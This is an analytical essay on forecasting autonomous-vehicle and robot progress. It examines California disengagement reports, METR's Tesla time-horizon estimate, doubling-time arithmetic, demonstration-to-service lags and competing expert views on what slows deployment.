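The fit to data through 2018 has a doubling time of about 13 months. It overestimated the next two years by less than a factor of two, but it was 19 times too high for 2023 and 64 times too high for 2025. The fit also depends heavily on 2015, and without that year the doubling time is 22 months.

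With two more years of data, the forecast would still have been too high. The six points from 2015 to 2020 lie close to a line (r = 0.96) with a doubling time of 15 months, and the standard 95% prediction range for 2023 is about 32,000 to 750,000 miles. The reported distance was below that range. A line through all eight years has a doubling time of 37 months, so including the later reports cuts the estimated rate of progress by more than half.

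The 2020 peak of about 30,000 miles per disengagement was partly luck. It is based on only 21 disengagements in just under 629,000 miles, so the underlying figure could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. Even so, growth had clearly stopped, and the distance fell sharply in 2021.

The trend was no better at predicting when a driverless service would start, because nobody knew what distance between disengagements was good enough. In early 2019, a forecaster using the 13-month doubling time could have chosen any of these thresholds:

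| Distance between disengagements judged good enough | Year the trend reaches it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 2018 |
| 100,000 miles | 2021 |
| 530,000 miles, about one reported crash for human drivers | 2024 |

Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, which is within this range. But to get the year right, the forecaster would have had to guess a threshold of about 45,000 miles between disengagements, which the cars never reached in California's reports. Waymo had already run cars with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, when its test cars in California disengaged once every 5,600 miles, so it was plainly using other evidence to decide when to remove the driver.

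### What the companies counted

Waymo's 2016 figures imply about 124 reported disengagements. Its report for that year, quoted in Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*, put the total number of switches out of automatic mode at "many thousands" a year, most of them routine. If the total was 5,000, reclassifying 1% of the routine ones as safety-related would have added about 49 to the reported count and cut the average distance between reported disengagements by more than a quarter.

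According to The Robot Report, some companies reported a takeover even if a simulation showed that the car would have coped, while others left such takeovers out. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* suggests that teams claiming more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were probably trying to count only true safety problems.

Cruise's disengagement figure is the least believable. The company reported no disengagements for 2023, the year in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. A forecaster who trusted the reports would have ranked Cruise above Waymo.

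A company can also improve its figure without changing its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that safety drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, and that engineers may change the threshold at which the car hands over control. Some figures are also based on very few disengagements. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went from 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023 to 60,682 in 2025, but the first figure comes from only four disengagements, so chance could explain much of the fall.

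Still, some of the early growth was real. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) found about 0.6 disengagements per thousand miles for Zoox over an earlier two-year period, or one every 1,700 miles. Reporting choices would have to favor Zoox heavily to explain the whole difference between that rate and its later figures.

In February 2019 Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had halved, but a year later it said that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt, then head of technology at Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. The companies had an interest in playing down a public ranking, but Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen 134% in 2019, so Vogt was criticising a measure on which his company was improving.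 Some forecasters kept using the measure, and the consultancy IDTechEx called it an important factor in its forecast for 2022 to 2042.

### Where the cars were tested

Changes in where the cars drove may matter more than definitions. Waymo's test mileage in California fell from 635,868 to 352,545 in 2017 because the company was concentrating on Phoenix, so the state's reports did not cover much of the work that led to the first service. In 2021 Waymo nearly quadrupled its California mileage to more than 2.3 million, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, so the reports for 2020 and 2021 may cover quite different driving.

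As a company's cars improve, the miles they drive most reliably also drop out of the disengagement record. California did not require disengagement reports for driving under a deployment permit, the licence for a commercial service. Once a company trusts its cars in an area, it can run them there without a safety driver and keep its supervised cars for new places and new software.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. A company's cars disengage once every 100,000 miles on familiar streets and once every 10,000 on new ones, and it tests equally on both. Its reported distance is

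1 / (0.5/100,000 + 0.5/10,000) ≈ 18,200 miles

The company then starts running its taxi service on the familiar streets and tests only on the new ones, so the reported distance falls to 10,000 miles even though no car has become less reliable. If the software later becomes twice as reliable everywhere, the reported distance rises to 20,000 miles, only 10% above its original value. Something like this probably happened to Waymo as its driverless service grew.

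Waymo tried a better way of using its disengagements in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles. It simulated what would have happened without each takeover, then counted the simulated contacts with other road users together with the actual ones. This method excludes unnecessary takeovers, but the result depends on the simulation's accuracy. It also holds the operating area constant, because all the miles came from the places and conditions in which Waymo meant to run without drivers.

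### California's new measures

California has now ended this series of annual figures. In February 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published what was due to be the last set under the old rules, which it announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). After comments from the industry, the state adopted new rules on 28 April, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions take effect later than others.

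Companies must now report several narrower things:

- system failures, meaning faults that stop the software from doing its part of the driving reliably
- driverless cars that get stuck
- traffic violations for which police issue a notice
- hard braking in tests, where a car on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more brakes at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s
- crashes and miles driven

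The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reporting because the data gave no meaningful insight into safety. It says the old rule covered every switch out of automatic mode, including precautionary and routine ones. Waymo had interpreted the rule to cover only certain safety-related events. If the regulator and the largest company disagreed about what to count, the trend in the counts was never very reliable.

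The new data should be better, because a hard-braking event has a numerical definition that leaves less to a company's judgement, and reports of stuck cars and system failures will also cover commercial services. Companies can still argue about what counts as a system failure, however. None of the new measures continues the old series, so forecasters will need several years of new data before fitting any trend.

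### METR's estimate for Tesla

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to put driving on the same scale as software work. The scale is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For driving, METR used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-supervised system, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

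The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with two apps on which owners record their drives. METR proceeded in four steps:

1. It dropped software versions with few city or motorway miles.
2. It weighted the rest as if owners drove equal distances on each kind of road.
3. It converted miles to hours, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on motorways.
4. It multiplied the average time between disengagements by ln 2, about 0.69.

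The last step follows from assuming a constant failure rate. If a car averages k hours between disengagements, its chance of driving t hours without one is e^(−t/k). Setting this to one half gives t = k ln 2.

Suppose a version disengages every 200 miles in cities and every 400 on motorways. Over 400 miles of each, it disengages three times in 20 hours of driving, so k is 6.7 hours and the horizon is 4.6 hours. A driver would have an even chance of completing a 4.6-hour trip without taking over, which is useful for a driver-assistance system but far too unreliable for a taxi. To have a 99.9% chance of completing a one-hour trip, the car would need to average about 1,000 hours between disengagements, 150 times the current k.

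METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. In software, mathematics and scientific questions, horizons doubled every two to six months. The assumed speeds and the factor ln 2 have little effect on the 20-month figure, because multiplying every version's result by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. A change in who records their drives or where they use the system could distort it. METR notes that owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. If they began using it in harder conditions as it improved, true progress was faster than measured.

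METR also thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but could not include Waymo because it does not publish the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's consumer product rather than self-driving in general.

Another weakness of the comparison with software is that METR used field data only for driving. For the other domains it used benchmarks, which it expects to be easier than real work in the same field, and it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was constant or growing. Some of the difference between 20 months and four may therefore come from comparing field performance with benchmarks. A fairer comparison would use the rate at which software agents' failures decline in ordinary offices.

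Electrek reports that Tesla confirmed in mid-2026 that it had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the first year of its taxi service. Even if none of those miles had included a crash, the formula for clean records would allow a true rate as high as one crash every 127,000 miles. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 530,000 miles.

### A thousandfold improvement

Take a car that needs a takeover every 500 miles. To go as far between takeovers as a human driver goes between reported crashes, it would have to improve roughly a thousandfold. With a steady doubling time d, an improvement by a factor F takes

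T = d × log₂F

A thousandfold improvement is almost exactly ten doublings, which would take 16.6 years at 20 months per doubling or 3.3 years at four months. Depending on which of these two published trends is used, such a car would arrive either while the next model was in development or after most of today's cars had been scrapped.

The target is also uncertain, because not every takeover prevents a crash. A hundredfold improvement would be enough if only one takeover in ten did, but a ten-thousandfold improvement would be needed if passengers and regulators wanted a car ten times safer than a human driver.

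| Improvement needed | 4 months (software) | 15 months (Waymo, 2015–2020) | 20 months (Tesla) | 37 months (Waymo, 2015–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.2 years | 8.3 years | 11.1 years | 20.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3.3 years | 12.5 years | 16.6 years | 30.7 years |
| 10,000-fold | 4.4 years | 16.6 years | 22.1 years | 41.0 years |

If reliability must improve a thousandfold, a tenfold error in the target lengthens or shortens the forecast time by a third, while a twofold error in the doubling time doubles or halves it. Forecasters should therefore spend more effort on estimating the growth rate than on the exact safety standard, although arguments about self-driving cars tend to focus on the standard.

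Even modest errors add up. Suppose the doubling time is 20 months give or take 25%, and the target is uncertain by a factor of three either way, which is about 16% of the ten doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

√(0.25² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.30

A standard deviation of 30 per cent of 16.6 years is about five years, so two standard deviations either way give a range of about seven to 26 years. This range still assumes that growth continues at some fixed rate, but Waymo's reports stopped following their trend after six years.

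### The lags so far

A forecaster could use past lags instead of growth rates, measuring how long earlier tasks took to go from a convincing demonstration to routine service. This table lists the cases with the clearest dates.

| Task | First convincing demonstration | Routine service | Lag | Longest lag observable by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides on motorways | 1995, Munich to Odense | 2025, suspended in 2026 | 30 years | 31 years |
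| Driverless taxis in cities | 2007, DARPA's Urban Challenge | 2020, Phoenix | 13 years | 19 years |
| Folding towels for businesses | 2010, Berkeley | About 2025 | 15 years | 16 years |
| Folding mixed laundry at home | 2015, Laundroid prototype | Not yet | 11 years so far | 11 years |
| Disaster work by humanoids | 2015, DARPA Robotics Challenge | Not yet | 11 years so far | 11 years |
| Stowing products in a warehouse | 2016, Amazon's contest | 2025, one warehouse | 9 years | 10 years |
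| Making beds in unfamiliar homes | 2026, Figure's rented homes | Not yet | Under a year so far | Under a year |

The four completed lags have a median of 14 years. Leaving out unfinished tasks tends to make this estimate too short. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the time elapsed so far for each unfinished task and gives a median of 15 years.

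One could easily choose other dates and get different lags. City taxis took ten years counting from Google's ten routes in 2010, but they are still not in routine service if remote assistance disqualifies them. Motorway driving took 38 years counting from Dickmanns's first van. It is also rather generous to count a single warehouse as routine service, or motorway rides that Waymo suspended after less than a year.

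The completed lags also seem to be getting shorter, from 30 years for a demonstration in the 1990s to nine for one in 2016, but this may be entirely an effect of measuring them in 2026. A task first demonstrated in 2016 could not have a completed lag of more than ten years by 2026, and three of the four completed lags are within a year of the longest that could have been observed by then.

These seven tasks are also not a fair sample. They are famous, and were chosen partly because the wait was long enough to be worth writing about. The Roomba would be a natural addition, but it became known as a product, with no comparably famous demonstration to measure the lag from. Even if the four completed cases were a random sample, the range from 9 to 30 years would have only an 87.5% chance of containing the true median.

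The table is too small and too mixed a reference class to predict when a product will arrive. It is reasonable evidence against expecting routine service within a year or two of a first good demonstration. The evidence is weaker for household robots, because neither of the two chores set in homes has a completed lag. The towel-folding and stowing robots work in prepared surroundings, so their lags are a poor guide to when robots will be able to do a family's laundry at home.

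### Slow adoption or slow engineering

How much the past lags tell us depends on what caused them, and people who know the field well disagree about this.

Brooks thinks forecasters confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in months. Getting from a well-engineered product to mass use takes 20 years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy. His example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969, whose free relative, Linux, Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Hardware takes longer because companies have to build factories, supply chains and customer support. Electrification and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

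When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The warning is fair, but his examples cannot establish a general rule, because he chose them and does not list technologies that spread fast. Waymo's recent growth fits his view poorly. Its driverless miles rose from 74,000 in 2020 to an annual rate of 200 million in mid-2026, doubling about every six months. Brooks would answer, correctly, that the fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, let alone the country.

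The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of a method from the development of products and from their adoption. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, companies and laws change, and that safety slows it further where mistakes can kill. On this view, a sudden jump in a robot's benchmark score would shorten only one part of the lag. The three years between Waymo's first cars without drivers and its first public service fit this account, and so does California's freeway ban. The account explains less about towel folding, where the robot was far too slow to sell for years even though no regulator was holding it back.

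Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla for five years, attributes more of the delay to engineering. He argues that each added nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time is only the first of many equal stages. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes an interview in which he recalls a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and says the job is still not nearly done.

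If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, and the amount of work done each year stays constant, reliability grows exponentially and can be extrapolated. Adding a nine takes 3.3 doublings of reliability, so METR's rate for Tesla implies five and a half years per nine. The number of nines a task needs would also explain much of the variation in lags. For example, driving a taxi needs more nines than folding towels because a collision can't be undone the way a bad fold can.

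Whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work depends on how the frequencies of faults are distributed. Suppose engineers fix faults one at a time, starting with the most common. If each fault is a fixed percentage rarer than the one before, every nine takes the same number of fixes. But if the frequency of the nth most common fault is proportional to 1/n², the failures left after n fixes are roughly proportional to 1/n, and each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. Progress would then slow sharply unless a single change could remove many faults at once.

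### Whether more data will shorten the lag

Retraining a policy on a larger and more varied dataset can correct thousands of rare errors that no engineer has listed, and a policy pretrained on everyday activities can learn a new chore with much less additional work. The best evidence so far is Figure's experiment, in which pretraining on video of people raised success in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. If large datasets do help in these ways, forecasts for the 2030s based on lags from the 2010s, when each team built its software almost from nothing, would be too pessimistic.

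This argument is plausible for the first nine of reliability, but nobody has shown that it works for the third or fourth. If the failure rate falls in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, a tenfold reduction takes 10^(1/α) times as much data, which is 100 times as much if α is 0.5 and 10,000 times as much if α is 0.25. Figure's two published success rates are not enough to estimate α. If α is high enough, a year of collecting video might provide enough data for the next nine, but if it is half as large, the data required could be impractical to collect.

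Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are making the same bet in driving. They are building "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor readings directly into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software on Waymo's cars, said that Waymo had tried such systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has also moved from many specialised programs to a few large learned ones, but it adds a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Both sides therefore agree that more data helps, but disagree about whether it can replace the other safeguards.

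### The false summit

Waymo also argues against extrapolating from a good record under supervision. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". Waymo says a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because supervisors and simulations can hide problems without anyone noticing.

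During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, requests for help overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, and its cars blocked junctions. No trend in miles per disengagement would have predicted this, because safety drivers would have taken the cars through the dead traffic lights and the company would have recorded a few extra disengagements.

Axios points out that the argument benefits Waymo, since accepting it would mean that every rival had to repeat years of expensive driving. The argument is also stronger than Waymo's own practice supports, because the company still drove more than 3.3 million supervised test miles in California in 2025 and must learn something from them. The state's new rules require supervised driving but don't treat it as enough. Before a company can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another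 50,000 without one. By the formula for clean records, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures are rarer than about one in 17,000 miles, so meeting this minimum doesn't prove that the cars are safe.

Tesla's taxi service should eventually test Waymo's claim. If Tesla drives tens of millions of miles without supervisors, publishes enough detail to check the results, and matches Waymo's injury rate soon after removing the supervisors, then its years of supervised driving prepared it better than Waymo claims. Its first 380,000 miles are too few to tell.
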